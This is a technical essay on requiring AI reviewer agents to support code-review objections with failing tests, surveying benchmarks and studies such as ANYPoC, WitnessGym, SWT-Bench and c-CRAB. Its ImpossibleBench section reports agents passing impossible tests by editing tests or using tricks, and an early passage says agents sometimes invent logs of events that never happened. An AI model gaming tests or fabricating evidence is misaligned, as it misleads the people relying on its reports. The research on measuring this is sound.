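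These checks exist because an ordinary coding agent is unreliable at judging its own proofs. According to Zhao and colleagues, training rewards models for output that looks successful. An agent that must either produce a proof or report that it can't will usually produce something, sometimes including a log of events that never happened.

The evaluation of ANYPoC used 192 bug reports, half of them true and half false. Half of each group came from the reporter agent, and the rest came from people who had filed them in the projects' bug trackers. The baselines were Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, and ANYPoC ran on the same two models as those agents. The researchers inspected every proof by hand.

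| System and model | True reports: valid proof | True: invalid proof | True: rejected | False reports: rejected | False: invalid proof | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 43 | 51 | 2 | 4 | 92 | $2.42 |
| ANYPoC, Opus 4.5 | 62 | 6 | 28 | 82 | 14 | $5.02 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 47 | 40 | 9 | 14 | 82 | $1.26 |
| ANYPoC, GPT-5.2-Codex | 61 | 2 | 33 | 92 | 4 | $2.61 |

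Across both models, ANYPoC produced 37% more valid proofs for true reports than the baselines and rejected 9.7 times as many false ones. Claude Code, one of the baselines, submitted a proof for 94 of the 96 true reports and 92 of the 96 false ones, so a submitted proof was almost no evidence that the bug existed. By the filter formula, its proofs multiplied the odds that a bug was real by 1.02, while ANYPoC's multiplied them by about 5 with Opus 4.5 and about 16 with GPT-5.2-Codex. A team that asks a reviewer agent for a failing test and accepts whatever it submits may therefore get no filtering.

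Zhao and colleagues chose the reports in a way that somewhat favours ANYPoC. They drew the reporter agent's 48 false reports from those that ANYPoC had already rejected during the bug hunt. The agent's true reports may have a similar bias, since a real bug that ANYPoC had dismissed could easily have gone unnoticed. The reports written by people don't have this problem, and ANYPoC rejected 40 or 47 of the 48 false ones, depending on the model, compared with 3 and 8 for the baselines, so the filtering result is still well supported.

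The gain in valid proofs is less certain. On the 48 true reports written by people, ANYPoC produced 24 valid proofs with Opus 4.5, compared with 17 for Claude Code. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it produced 26, compared with 24 for Codex. With either model, ANYPoC produced no valid proof for about half of these confirmed bugs, so a strict rule requiring one would have rejected those reports.

It is also unclear how much of the filtering comes from requiring a proof. On average, the two versions of ANYPoC rejected 87 of the 96 false reports. The analyser rejected 62.5 of those before any test existed, the generator gave up on another 18, and the checker threw out 6.5. Most of the rejections therefore came from a careful fact-check by an agent that could search the code, which a team could adopt without any evidence rule. Many of the same reports might have failed later if the analyser had let them through,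 but the researchers did not run the false reports without it. The checker's small share still matters, because without it about 15 or 16 false reports would have reached a person with a proof attached, instead of 9.

GPT-5.2-Codex rejected more reports at the analysis stage than Opus 4.5 did, which made it cheaper and let fewer false reports through. But it also rejected more true reports, 33 compared with 28 for Opus 4.5.

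ANYPoC costs about twice as much per report as the agent it runs on. To test whether the extra spending alone explained the difference in results, Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Code twice on every report, at a total cost of $4.67 per report. The two runs together produced valid proofs for 56 reports, compared with 62 for ANYPoC. But someone would have had to check 366 submitted proofs to find them, compared with 82 for ANYPoC.

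In a separate run on the 96 true reports, without the analyser, the generator produced 65 valid proofs with the knowledge base and 56 without it. The knowledge base also reduced the average cost per report from $5.02 to $4.67, because the agent spent less effort rediscovering how to build and debug each project.

In the full bug hunt, ANYPoC checked roughly 2,700 reports, and three of the researchers reviewed the ones it accepted. This left 121 new bugs. Developers have confirmed 108 of them and fixed 92, and the projects adopted 46 of the proofs as regression tests. At the costs in the table, checking 2,700 reports would cost about $7,000 to $13,600, or $58 to $112 per new bug, and probably less because ANYPoC tends to reject false reports early. Nobody knows how many of the rejected reports described real bugs.

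ANYPoC examines existing code, whereas a reviewer agent examines a change, which is usually smaller and has a parent version to compare against. The experiment also had no author agent, so it measured only the filter, not whether filtering would improve the code a team of agents produces.

### Crashes that no user can cause

*FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a setting where most crashes were false alarms, even though a crash seems like the safest evidence a reviewer could offer because it needs no specification. OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a Google system, uses language models to set up *fuzzing*, which means running code on large numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. For each function it tests, the system writes a *harness*, a small program that turns random bytes into arguments and calls the function directly. In a trial on 1,555 functions from 336 open-source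 projects, running the harnesses produced 5,080 crashes, and an agent that investigates crashes attributed about 70% of them to the harness.

LibRaw, a library that reads photographs in cameras' raw formats, shows how this happens. One of its functions needs a complete image record but does not check for one. The harness passed it a block of random bytes, and when the block was too short, the function read past the end and crashed. If LibRaw always builds the record properly before calling the function, no photograph can trigger that crash.

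Amusuo and colleagues tried to prevent such crashes by having an agent read the function and its callers beforehand and list the conditions a harness must respect. The share of harnesses that met all the listed conditions rose from 39% to 63%, but the number of crashes fell by only 3–8%. Of the 20 remaining crashes the researchers examined, 12 had started in other functions that the harness also called but the agent had not analysed.

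They had more success filtering out false claims after the first investigation had made them. For each crash that investigation had blamed on the program, another agent traced the callers to see whether normal use could cause it. The agent dismissed 57% to 65% of the crashes. In one case, the crashing function read the last two bytes of a buffer that held only one. The project's own program always rejects buffers shorter than three bytes before calling that function, so the crash could not occur there.

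It is unclear how many of those dismissals were right. The researchers reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses by hand and found only 10 reliable. When they ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, it reached the same verdict all three times for 68% of them. Some of the disagreements were about facts, but others were about what counts as normal use. One analysis assumed that a user might set a value to zero, and another assumed that nobody would. In another case, outsiders could cause the crash through three public functions, but the project always called them correctly. Reviewers of a library will often face this kind of disagreement, because the library's developers don't control who calls it.

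These agents added about 8 cents to a cost of 86 cents per harness, so expense is no obstacle. Their weakness is that a model has to argue about whether the failure could happen. A team can avoid much of that argument by requiring the reviewer to cause the failure through the program's public interface, because the run then shows that a user could trigger it. Amusuo and colleagues propose something similar as future work. This requirement would make the reviewer's job harder, since a bug deep inside a program may take a complicated input to reach, and more real bugs would go unproven.

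### Reports that all come with a failing test

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) is in effect a large trial of bug reports backed by failing tests. A *property-based test* states a rule that should hold for every valid input, for example that decoding an encoded message returns the original. A library then generates inputs to find one that breaks the rule. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 read Python code, proposed properties, wrote the tests and ran them. The researchers instructed it to test only behavior explicitly claimed in the code, and to reconsider each failure before reporting it.

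The agent worked through 933 modules in 100 popular packages and filed 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and found that 28 (56%) described valid bugs and 16 (32%) were also worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The share was probably lower across all 984 reports, because the sample left out the fifth that a model had ranked least convincing. The two reviewers often disagreed at first, which suggests that people find it hard to decide what is a bug even when they have a failing test.

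Some of the mistakes came from misjudging what the code was intended to do. One test asserted that dateutil's `easter()` function should always return a Sunday. It sometimes doesn't for the Julian calendar, which the maintainers said was intended, though they agreed it was confusing. In the requests package, the agent found that a class named `LookupDict` did not behave like a Python dictionary. Someone had made the same complaint in 2022, and the maintainer had replied that the class was never meant to. The name and the code both supported the agent's expectation, so an instruction to rely on evidence did not help.

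Ranking the reports afterwards did help. Maaz and colleagues wrote a scoring guide and had Opus 4.1 apply it to every report. Of the 21 reports with full marks, 18 (86%) were valid. But these were a tiny fraction of all the reports, and reviewing only them would delay or lose the agent's other valid finds. The whole run cost $5.56 per report, or $9.93 per valid bug if 56% of all the reports were valid.

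*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten harder programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. The agent's tests produced 627 distinct failures. Two researchers classified 30 of these and judged 9 (30%) to be real faults. An older method that writes tests from the documentation without running them did worse, with 4 out of 30, but the samples are too small to confirm the difference.

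The two studies judged different things, so the drop from 56% to 30% does not mean the newer model is worse. Maaz and colleagues judged reports that the agent had decided to submit. Naziri and colleagues judged failures from half an hour of further random testing after the agent had finished, so it had no chance to reject any of them as false alarms. Still, 30% is a useful estimate of how often a failing test reveals a real bug before anyone has examined it, even with a strong model.

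The reports sent to maintainers fared far better. The researchers filed 180 reports from the agent's tests, 44 of which duplicated bugs that others had reported in the meantime. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected 3, and not yet answered the rest. One of the tests shows what a well-supported objection looks like. The manual for cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, allows a step after an asterisk, as in `*/2`. In the day-of-week field, this means every second day starting from Sunday, which excludes Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared its output with that of a cronie tool that lists upcoming runs. The tool listed a run at midnight on Monday. Anyone can check this bug claim against the manual without understanding cronie's code.

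### What agents do when a test is wrong

If a wrong test gets through the filter, the author agent may change correct code to satisfy it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) comes closest to measuring this. It alters the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. *EPISTEME* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, describes two kinds of alteration. In some tasks, one assertion requires a wrong value, much like reviewer B's test for an empty list. In others, two assertions require different values for the same input. In both cases, no program that follows the specification can pass, so the right response is to report the faulty test.

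An agent can therefore pass only by taking a shortcut. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) quotes a definition of the benchmark's "cheating rate" as the share of these tasks that the agent passes. GPT-5 passed 54.0% of the tasks with conflicting assertions in the version built from SWE-bench, even though the prompts were meant to discourage cheating. Models cheated less on a version built from shorter contest problems. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer OpenAI models showed less improvement.

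The 54% doesn't measure how often a reviewer's wrong test would ruin correct code, because an agent can also pass by deleting or editing the test, which leaves the code alone. When two assertions conflict, no ordinary change to the code can satisfy both, so the agent can pass only by some kind of trick. Tasks with a single wrong assertion would be a better comparison. The agent also receives the tests as part of its assignment, and it might be more sceptical of a test it knew was another agent's objection. The model tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025.

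Even so, the result makes it hard to rely on the author agent as a safeguard. Two of Bui's models ended up with broken code after only 5% and 8% of mistaken complaints. Those were different models on different tasks, so the gap between Bui's rates and this result doesn't measure the effect of adding a test, but it is consistent with the suspicion that agents resist a wrong test less than a wrong remark.

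If the system freezes the reviewer's test, as *ExecCritic* does, and the test is wrong, the author agent can make it pass only by changing correct code. An evidence rule must therefore allow the author agent to say that the test contradicts the specification, and somebody other than the two agents must decide who is right before the code changes.

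## Experiments on writing a failing test for a real bug

A reviewer agent that has found a real bug may still fail to write a test that exposes it, and a hard rule then discards a correct objection. In the filter formula, *s* is the chance that a correct objection gets an accepted test, and the worked example uses an assumed value of 0.6. Several research groups have measured something close to *s* by giving agents a known bug and asking for a test that fails because of it.

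### Planted bugs and hidden tests

In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from existing tests to guarantee that each bug in their benchmark could be exposed by a test. They recorded which functions each test called in six Java projects, including Dubbo, a framework that lets programs on different machines call each other. A coding agent then planted a bug in one of those functions, and the researchers kept the bug only if the test passed on the clean project and failed on the altered one. They deleted the contents of the test before evaluating other agents, so those agents had to write their own. They kept about 63% of the attempted bugs, and the final 1,300 cases cost about $16,500 to build.

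The cases cover ten types of bug, such as a condition that compares a value with itself or a branch that forgets to update a counter. In 688 of the 1,300 cases, the bug is an inverted guard, meaning that the condition that decides which inputs the code should handle is reversed. Because these types come from public examples, the researchers also had an agent rewrite the surrounding code in one to ten steps. A step might route a call through an extra helper function or make the bug appear only on rare inputs. After each step, they reran the test to confirm that it still failed.

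Planted bugs may not resemble real ones, so Qi and colleagues paired 700 of them with historical bugs and asked two language models to pick the more realistic patch in each pair. The models chose the historical bug about 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. When the researchers added clumsy code to the planted bugs, the models chose correctly 92% and 85% of the time. The planted bugs therefore look realistic, but this doesn't show that they are as hard to trigger as real ones.

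Each agent received the buggy project, the type and location of the bug, and the command that would run its test. In half of the runs, it also received the *execution context*, a list of the functions that the hidden test had called. The agent could edit only test files and had three attempts of up to 30 minutes each. The test had to compile and fail because of the planted bug. The table gives the success rate on a random sample of 900 cases.

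| Agent and model | Without execution context | With execution context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 70.7% | 68.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1% | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.0% | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenCode, GLM-4.7 | 44.2% | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| OpenHands, Devstral 2 | 30.2% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder | 17.1% | 19.3% | 18.2% |

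Even the best pairing failed on about three bugs in ten, although it was given each bug's location and type. If a reviewer did equally well, a hard rule would discard 31 of every 100 real bugs it found. At the weakest pairing's rate, the rule would discard 82. The whole evaluation cost about $8,700, and this comparison alone took 10,800 runs, so the average run cost at most about 81 cents.

The success rates may be slightly too high. The stated criteria don't require the agent's test to pass on the clean project, so a test with a wrong expected value might have counted as a success. On the other hand, stronger models are now available.

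### What makes such a test hard to write

One of the planted bugs affects how Dubbo looks up a setting that applies to a single method of a service. The code should search a table of such settings if the table has entries. The bug inverts this check, so the lookup returns nothing when it should return the stored value. To expose the bug, a test has to build an address object with several settings, at least one of them for a particular method, then look up that setting and assert that the stored value comes back. The rewriting steps had also hidden the bug behind two extra layers of function calls and restricted it to rare inputs.

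The order of calls can matter as much as the input. In another type of bug, a Java class defines when two of its objects are equal but doesn't give equal objects the same hash code, the number some collections use to decide where to store an object. A test that only compares two equal objects will pass. To expose the bug, the test has to store one object in such a collection and then look it up with the other.

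The agent therefore learns little about how to trigger a bug from the bug's location. Even the execution context raised success by only 2.2 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the agent. A list of functions doesn't include the values to pass to them, the state the program has to be in, or the right answer.

Qi and colleagues tested agents on 400 inverted guards and found that they did much worse when the hidden test called many functions. The table shows the results for the two best pairings when they had the execution context.

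| Functions called by the hidden test | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 80% | 76% |
| 41–70 | 76% | 68% |
| 71–120 | 64% | 56% |
| 121–150 | 52% | 40% |

More complicated code around the bug had a similar effect. Codex succeeded on 80% of the inverted guards after one rewriting step and on 59% after ten. The type of bug made a smaller difference for Codex. When it had the execution context, it succeeded on 64% to 84% of the 50 cases of each type.

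So an evidence rule will usually keep a real bug that appears as soon as a test calls one function, but it is much more likely to discard one that needs a long chain of setup. Nothing suggests that the second kind is less harmful. A team with a hard rule might see a steady supply of well-supported objections and not notice that nearly all of them concern bugs that are easy to reproduce.

The benchmark also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Qi and colleagues excluded tests that depend on outside services, network access or unpredictable timing, as well as bugs without a clear failure, such as code that is merely slow.

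### From bug reports to tests

An older line of research starts from bug reports that people write in ordinary language. These reports rarely include a test. In *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that only 4% of the reports in Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, came with one. They explain that writing a good test requires some knowledge of the bug's cause, which users and developers on other teams often lack.

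LIBRO, a system from 2022, was one of the first to use a language model to write failing tests from bug reports. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, LIBRO gives the model a few old bug reports with their tests, adds the new report, and asks several times for a test. It inserts each generated test into the most similar existing test file and keeps those that compile and fail. It then groups the tests by how they fail and shows developers one from each group, starting with the largest. LIBRO doesn't give the model the results of running its tests, so the model cannot correct its mistakes.

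Google's agent works in steps instead, using commands to examine the code and edit the test. Cheng and colleagues tried it on 80 bugs that Google's developers had reported and fixed, in projects written in six programming languages. It produced a test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards for 28% of the bugs, compared with 10% for a version of LIBRO that they adapted to Google's code. They inspected the successful tests by hand and found that 67% were identical or equivalent to the developers' test. The other third may still be correct, since different tests can expose the same bug.

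Many other researchers have used SWT-Bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues from Python projects. The agent receives the issue report and the code from before the fix, and must write a test that fails on that code and passes once the benchmark applies the developers' fix. The *Verified* subset contains 433 issues whose reports people have checked for clarity.

Issue2Test used execution more than LIBRO did. According to *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Issue2Test analyses the cause of the bug, works out the project's testing conventions, and revises its test in response to error messages. The paper's own system, also called ReProAgent, divides the job into four stages: finding the suspicious code, working out the cause, planning the test and writing it. It can search a map of which functions call which, and it costs about 14 cents per issue.

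*DPIAgent* (2026) uses only two stages. In the first, the agent can read code but has no tool for writing tests. To move on, it must write a summary of the bug's location and cause, the expected and actual behaviour, a way to trigger the bug, similar existing tests, and a plan. In the second stage, it loses its exploration tools and gets tools for editing and running tests. A reviewer's objection, if it is a good one, would already contain much of that summary.

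The table shows success rates on SWT-Bench Verified. It includes Claude Code, a general coding agent not designed specifically for this task, for comparison.

| System | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIBRO | GPT-4o | 17.8% |
| Issue2Test | GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% |
| ReProAgent | GPT-5-mini | 70.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% |
| DPIAgent | GPT-5-mini | 74.3% |
| DPIAgent | GPT-5 | 81.8% |
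| DPIAgent with test selection | GPT-5 | 86.2% |

Much of the improvement comes from better models, so the rows are not a fair comparison of designs. *DPIAgent* allows a fairer comparison because it builds on an existing agent, SWE-Agent. Its two-stage design and search tools added 14.2 points to SWE-Agent's success rate with GPT-5-mini, 9.2 with GPT-5 and only 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.5. A team whose reviewer runs on a strong model may therefore gain little from a special test-writing procedure.

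A reviewer could borrow the test selection method in the last row. The system rewords the bug report five times and writes a test for the original and for each rewording. Another agent drafts three fixes. The system prefers the test that fails on the current code and passes under the most fixes. This screens out tests that no repair could satisfy, although a faulty test could still get through if a draft fix shares its mistake.

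### Whether the failure matches the report

A test can fail for reasons unrelated to the reported bug, so Zhang and colleagues do not assume that a failing test reproduces the bug. Their example comes from Django, a framework for building websites, which can attach extra tags to the messages it shows users. If the tags are an empty string, saving and reloading the message turns them into `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. ReProAgent's test creates a message with an empty string for its tags, encodes and decodes it, and asserts that the empty string is still there.

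If the test passes, ReProAgent has to revise it. If the test fails, the agent compares the report, the test and the result of the run in pairs:

- The test should target the behaviour in the report, under the conditions that the report gives.
- The failure should follow from what the test checks, not from a syntax error, a missing library or a badly configured environment.
- The error should be the one that the report describes.

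ReProAgent accepts the test only if all three comparisons succeed. Otherwise, it revises the test and tries again, up to 20 times. Successful cases needed 1.29 rounds on average, and 90% needed no more than five.

This is an automated version of the acceptance check's fifth step, in which the failure has to match the objection. It is hard to tell how much the comparison itself contributes, because Zhang and colleagues removed it only together with the whole cycle of running and revising the test. Success on SWT-Bench Verified then fell from 60.1% to 22.9% with the model Qwen3-Coder, but an agent that can't revise its test after running it would probably do badly anyway.

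The comparison also depends on the report being true. That is safe on SWT-Bench, where every report describes a bug that somebody later fixed, but a reviewer's objection may be false. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor *DPIAgent* measured how often their systems would produce a convincing failure for a false report. The experiments therefore measure *s* but not *f*, the chance that a wrong objection gets through. An agent that keeps revising until something fails could raise both.

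A good test also helps with repairing the bug. Cheng and colleagues found that Google's automated repair system produced plausible fixes for 30% more bugs when it had the generated tests. Zhang and colleagues used ReProAgent's tests to check the output of a simple repair program, which could then try again up to five times. Successful repairs rose from 293 to 346 out of 800. Some of that gain may come from the extra tries, but without a test the program would have had no signal for when to retry.

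### When the agent has to find the bug first

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a position closer to a reviewer's. Its benchmark, Active-SWE, contains 400 tasks from GitHub projects in eight languages. In each task, the agent sees a project as it was before developers fixed at least one bug. In 100 of the tasks, they fixed two or more. The agent receives no bug report, only a list of general bug categories and the names of the files, usually one or two, that the developers later changed. It has to find and fix whatever serious bugs it can, then write a test for each bug it claims to have fixed.

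Li and colleagues score the result in two ways. They use the project's own tests to decide whether the agent fixed all the recorded bugs, and they check whether every bug the agent claimed has a valid test. A valid test must fail before the agent's patch and pass after it, and a judge model must agree that it exposes a real bug. All the models in the table ran inside Claude Code.

| Model | Fixed all the recorded bugs | Supported every claimed bug |
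|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.8% | 57.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 53.8% |

The stronger models could usually support their claims, but they seldom fixed the bugs that the developers had recorded. The lack of a report explains much of this. On a subset of the tasks, Opus 4.8 fixed the recorded bugs in 59% of cases with a report and 26% without one, while GLM-5.2 fixed them in 58% and 17%.

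The 20% is a low estimate of how often an agent notices the recorded bug, because the agent also had to repair it correctly. The 75% is harder to interpret. A task fails if even one of its claims is unsupported, so the rate for individual claims could be higher. But the same agent wrote both the test and the patch. If it misunderstood what the code should do, it could write a test that checks for the wrong behaviour and a patch that produces it, and only the judge model could catch the mistake.

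In one comparison, the judge accepted the claims in 69% of tasks and human experts in 68%. The similar totals are reassuring, but they can hide disagreements about individual bugs. The experts also matched 48% of the bugs that Opus 4.8 supported to recorded bugs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. The rest could be real bugs that nobody had noticed, but Li and colleagues don't report asking the projects' maintainers about them.

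GLM-5.2 did much worse when it had more files to review. On a sample of tasks, it supported all its claims 70% of the time with the original list of files, 60% with 20 extra files, and only 15% when it had to review every source file in the project. The share of tasks in which it fixed the recorded bugs fell from 15% to 2.5%. GLM-5.2 also reviewed two small libraries with ten recorded bugs each. It fixed none when it reviewed each library in one pass. When it reviewed two files at a time, it fixed two bugs in one library and one in the other.

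The software around the model also affected the results. On another subset, Opus 4.8 supported all its claims in 73% of tasks inside Claude Code but in only 25% inside SWE-agent. A low rate of supported objections may therefore reflect a team's tools as much as its reviewer.

### How far the rates apply to a reviewer

The task in these experiments is easier than review in some ways. In Qi and colleagues' benchmark and in SWT-Bench, every bug is real and a test can expose it, so an agent whose test passes can assume that it needs another input. A reviewer can't tell whether the input was wrong or the bug doesn't exist, so it may give up on a real bug too early. SWT-Bench's issues, fixes and tests are also public, so a model may have been trained on them. Qi and colleagues planted new bugs partly to avoid this problem. ANYPoC's results suggest that success rates may also be lower for very large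 programs.

Other differences favour the reviewer. It starts with a change, often a short one, whereas an agent working from a bug report has to search the whole project. ReProAgent identified the faulty code in only 170 of 430 issues on SWT-Bench Verified. It succeeded on 85% of those and 61% of the rest. The 170 issues were probably easier in other ways too, but a reviewer would still benefit from knowing where to look.

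If the change was supposed to preserve some behaviour, the reviewer can also take the expected result from the parent version. Agents did not have that option in any of these benchmarks.

None of the experiments measured how often a reviewer agent can write a test for its own correct objection to a change. For a strong current model, a value of *s* between 0.5 and 0.8 seems reasonable for bugs that a test can show, with lower values for bugs that need a lot of setup. The 0.6 in the worked example is plausible, though perhaps slightly low.

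Suppose a change contains 100 defects, the reviewer notices 30 of them, and *s* is 0.7. The reviewer supports 21 objections with a test, and a hard rule discards the other 9. Those 9 are few compared with the 70 defects the reviewer never noticed, but they are 30% of its valid objections.

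## Review comments that a failing test cannot express

A more capable agent could write tests for more of the real bugs it finds, but it still couldn't write a fair test for reviewer C's complaint that `last_page` duplicates a helper elsewhere in the codebase, because that complaint isn't about what the program does when it runs. How much a hard rule excludes depends on how many review comments are of this kind.

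### Turning human comments into tests

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring this in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*. To build c-CRAB, a benchmark for review tools, they took 1,313 comments that human reviewers had left on 671 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and tried to turn each comment into a fail-to-pass test.

The researchers filtered the comments in three steps. First, GPT-5.2 kept only those that named a specific, objectively checkable problem, using a prompt the researchers had tuned on 100 comments they labelled themselves. It then had up to three attempts to write a test for each remaining comment, and it could see the file both before and after the repair. Finally, Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised the code using the comment but not the test, and the researchers kept the comment only if the revised code passed the test.

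| Stage | Comments left | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,313 | 100% |
| Objectively checkable | 595 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 wrote a fail-to-pass test | 481 | 37% |
| An agent could act on the comment | 234 | 18% |
| The test runs the code | 42 | 3% |

The last row counts only *behavioural tests*, which run the code and check what it does. The other 192 were *structural tests*, which inspect the source text or the interface, for instance by searching a file for a particular word.

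A review comment on python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots, suits a behavioural test. The change added a check that rejects malformed keyboard layouts. A reviewer noticed that the check looked inside the first row before confirming that the row was a list. The test calls the check with the layout `[1]` and asserts that it returns `False`, but the original code raises an exception.

The 3% is probably too low. The final stage discarded 247 working tests because the agent had not made the right repair, which has little to do with whether a test can express the comment. If 18% of all 481 tests were behavioural, the same share as among the 234 that remained, that would be about 86 tests, or nearly 7% of all comments. The share may have been different among the discarded tests, but even if all 247 were behavioural, the total would be only 22% of comments.

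Many of the dropped comments were also conversation, such as thanks, praise and requests for clarification, and a rule that ignores these misses no defects. As a share of the 595 checkable comments, the range is about 7% to 14.5%.

Two features of the method bias the estimate in opposite directions. The model that wrote the tests could see the repaired code, which a reviewer never can, so a reviewer would probably write fewer successful tests. But a test only had to fail before the repair and pass after it, and it could easily do that by searching for a word that appears only in the repaired file. Some of the 192 structural tests may therefore have had a behavioural equivalent that nobody looked for. Even with generous allowances for both, a rule that accepts only behavioural tests would exclude most of what human reviewers write.

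### How a structural test turns an opinion into a failure

Accepting structural tests would let far more comments through, since 481 of the 595 checkable comments ended up with some kind of test. But almost any preference can become a structural test. Suppose that a reviewer simply dislikes the `//` operator in `last_page`:

```
def test_last_page():
    last_page(10, 5)
    assert "//" not in inspect.getsource(last_page)
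```

The second line runs the function and ignores the result. The third fetches the function's source text and fails if it contains `//`. The test fails every time on the change and passes as soon as the author divides some other way. A record of which lines ran would show that the test ran the code under review. Comparing against the parent version doesn't help, because `last_page` didn't exist there. Only the last step of the acceptance check, in which someone traces the expectation to a specification, reliably rejects this test.

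Zhang and colleagues describe a case from PostHog, a website analytics tool. A change stored a list of column names in a database, using a `CharField` limited to 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a `TextField`, which has no such limit, because somebody might enter three 60-character names and run out of space. The benchmark's test passes only if the source contains `TextField`. When Claude Code reviewed the same change, it also objected to the limit, but it suggested the 400 characters that a similar field already had. The agent that acted on this advice wrote code that failed the test.

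Zhang and colleagues count this in the test's favour, because a language-model judge had treated the two comments as equivalent while the test picked out the one that removed the limit altogether. Their reasoning is sound for a benchmark that measures agreement with human reviewers, but it would be a poor reason to block code. In the line of code they print, the limit applies to each name separately, so three names of 60 characters fit. A behavioural test of the reviewer's example would have passed on the original code, and a strict rule requiring a failing test would have dropped the objection.

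A test that saves a 201-character name would have been fairer. It would fail on the original code and pass with either reviewer's repair. The team would then only have to decide whether names that long are worth supporting.

Structural tests are still useful when they enforce something the team has already agreed on. If the documentation lists a `timeout` argument for a function, a test for that argument is legitimate because other people's code may rely on it. Many teams also run *linters*, programs that search source code for forbidden patterns. These checks are structural tests too, but the team chose them before the review began. A workable compromise is to accept a structural test from a reviewer agent only if the agent cites a rule that existed before the change.

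### What the review tools found

Zhang and colleagues ran four review tools on the 184 pull requests that remained in the benchmark. Claude Code then revised each pull request according to each tool's comments, and the researchers ran the tests on the result.

| Review tool | Comments written | Behavioural tests passed | Structural tests passed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
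| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |
| Devin | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |

Together, the four tools led to repairs for 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. Human reviewers score 100% only because their comments defined the tests and the researchers discarded any comment the agent couldn't act on.

The tools did better on behavioural tests, and three of them tied at 16 out of 42. The structural scores are harder to interpret. In the PostHog case, the tool found the problem but suggested a different fix, which the benchmark counted as a failure. Two of the researchers compared 50 sampled tests with the original comments and reported 84% agreement. They attribute the disagreements to tests that covered only part of a comment or fitted one implementation too closely.

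A low score therefore doesn't mean that a tool's comments were wrong. The researchers judged 77 of 92 sampled tool comments useful, counting suggestions for improvement as well as valid problems. The sample came from only six pull requests. The researchers also did not try to write a failing test for each of the 77 comments, so the result doesn't show how many an evidence rule would have kept.

The tools also raised edge cases and testing more often than the human reviewers did, and design, documentation and maintainability less often. They raised security and efficiency about as often as the humans did. A failing test can usually express an edge case, but not a request for more tests. The estimate of 3% to 7% is therefore probably too low for reviewer agents, which raise more problems that a test can express.

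*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) provides similar evidence from a study of the review agent CodeRabbit. About 76% of the agent's comments concerned *functional* problems, which can make a program fail when it runs, and 24% concerned *evolvability*, or how easy the code is to understand and change. Developers rejected 56% of the functional comments and 57% of the evolvability comments. If rejection rates reflect quality, a rule that discards evolvability comments will not produce a more accurate list.

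### Design

*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) reports that about 75% of the findings from human code reviews did not affect the software's visible function. The study covered nine reviews at a software company, which produced 388 findings, and 23 by students, which produced 371. It counted anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality, and classed a finding as functional whenever the researchers were unsure. With false positives removed, evolvability problems, which make code harder to understand or change, made up 77% of the findings at the company and 85% among the students.

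The developers had tested the code before these reviews, so some functional defects were already gone. But the proportion doesn't seem specific to one company or university, since *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar 75:25 split among more than 1,400 changes made to code under review in two open-source projects.

Mäntylä and Lassenius conclude that methods based on running the code cannot detect evolvability defects. The same conclusion follows from how *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) defines evolvability comments in the MCR-Bench benchmark, as improvements that leave externally observable behaviour unchanged. A test that observes only that behaviour gives the same result before and after such an improvement, so it can't be a fail-to-pass test.

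A hard rule does little harm when it drops the simplest of these comments. In both sets of reviews, about a tenth of the evolvability defects concerned layout, such as indentation, and automatic formatters can fix nearly all of them. Structural problems made up 55% of the evolvability defects at the company. Some involved misplaced or unused code. Others required a different approach, such as replacing a hand-written routine with one the programming language already provides. Reviewer C's objection is much like this last kind.

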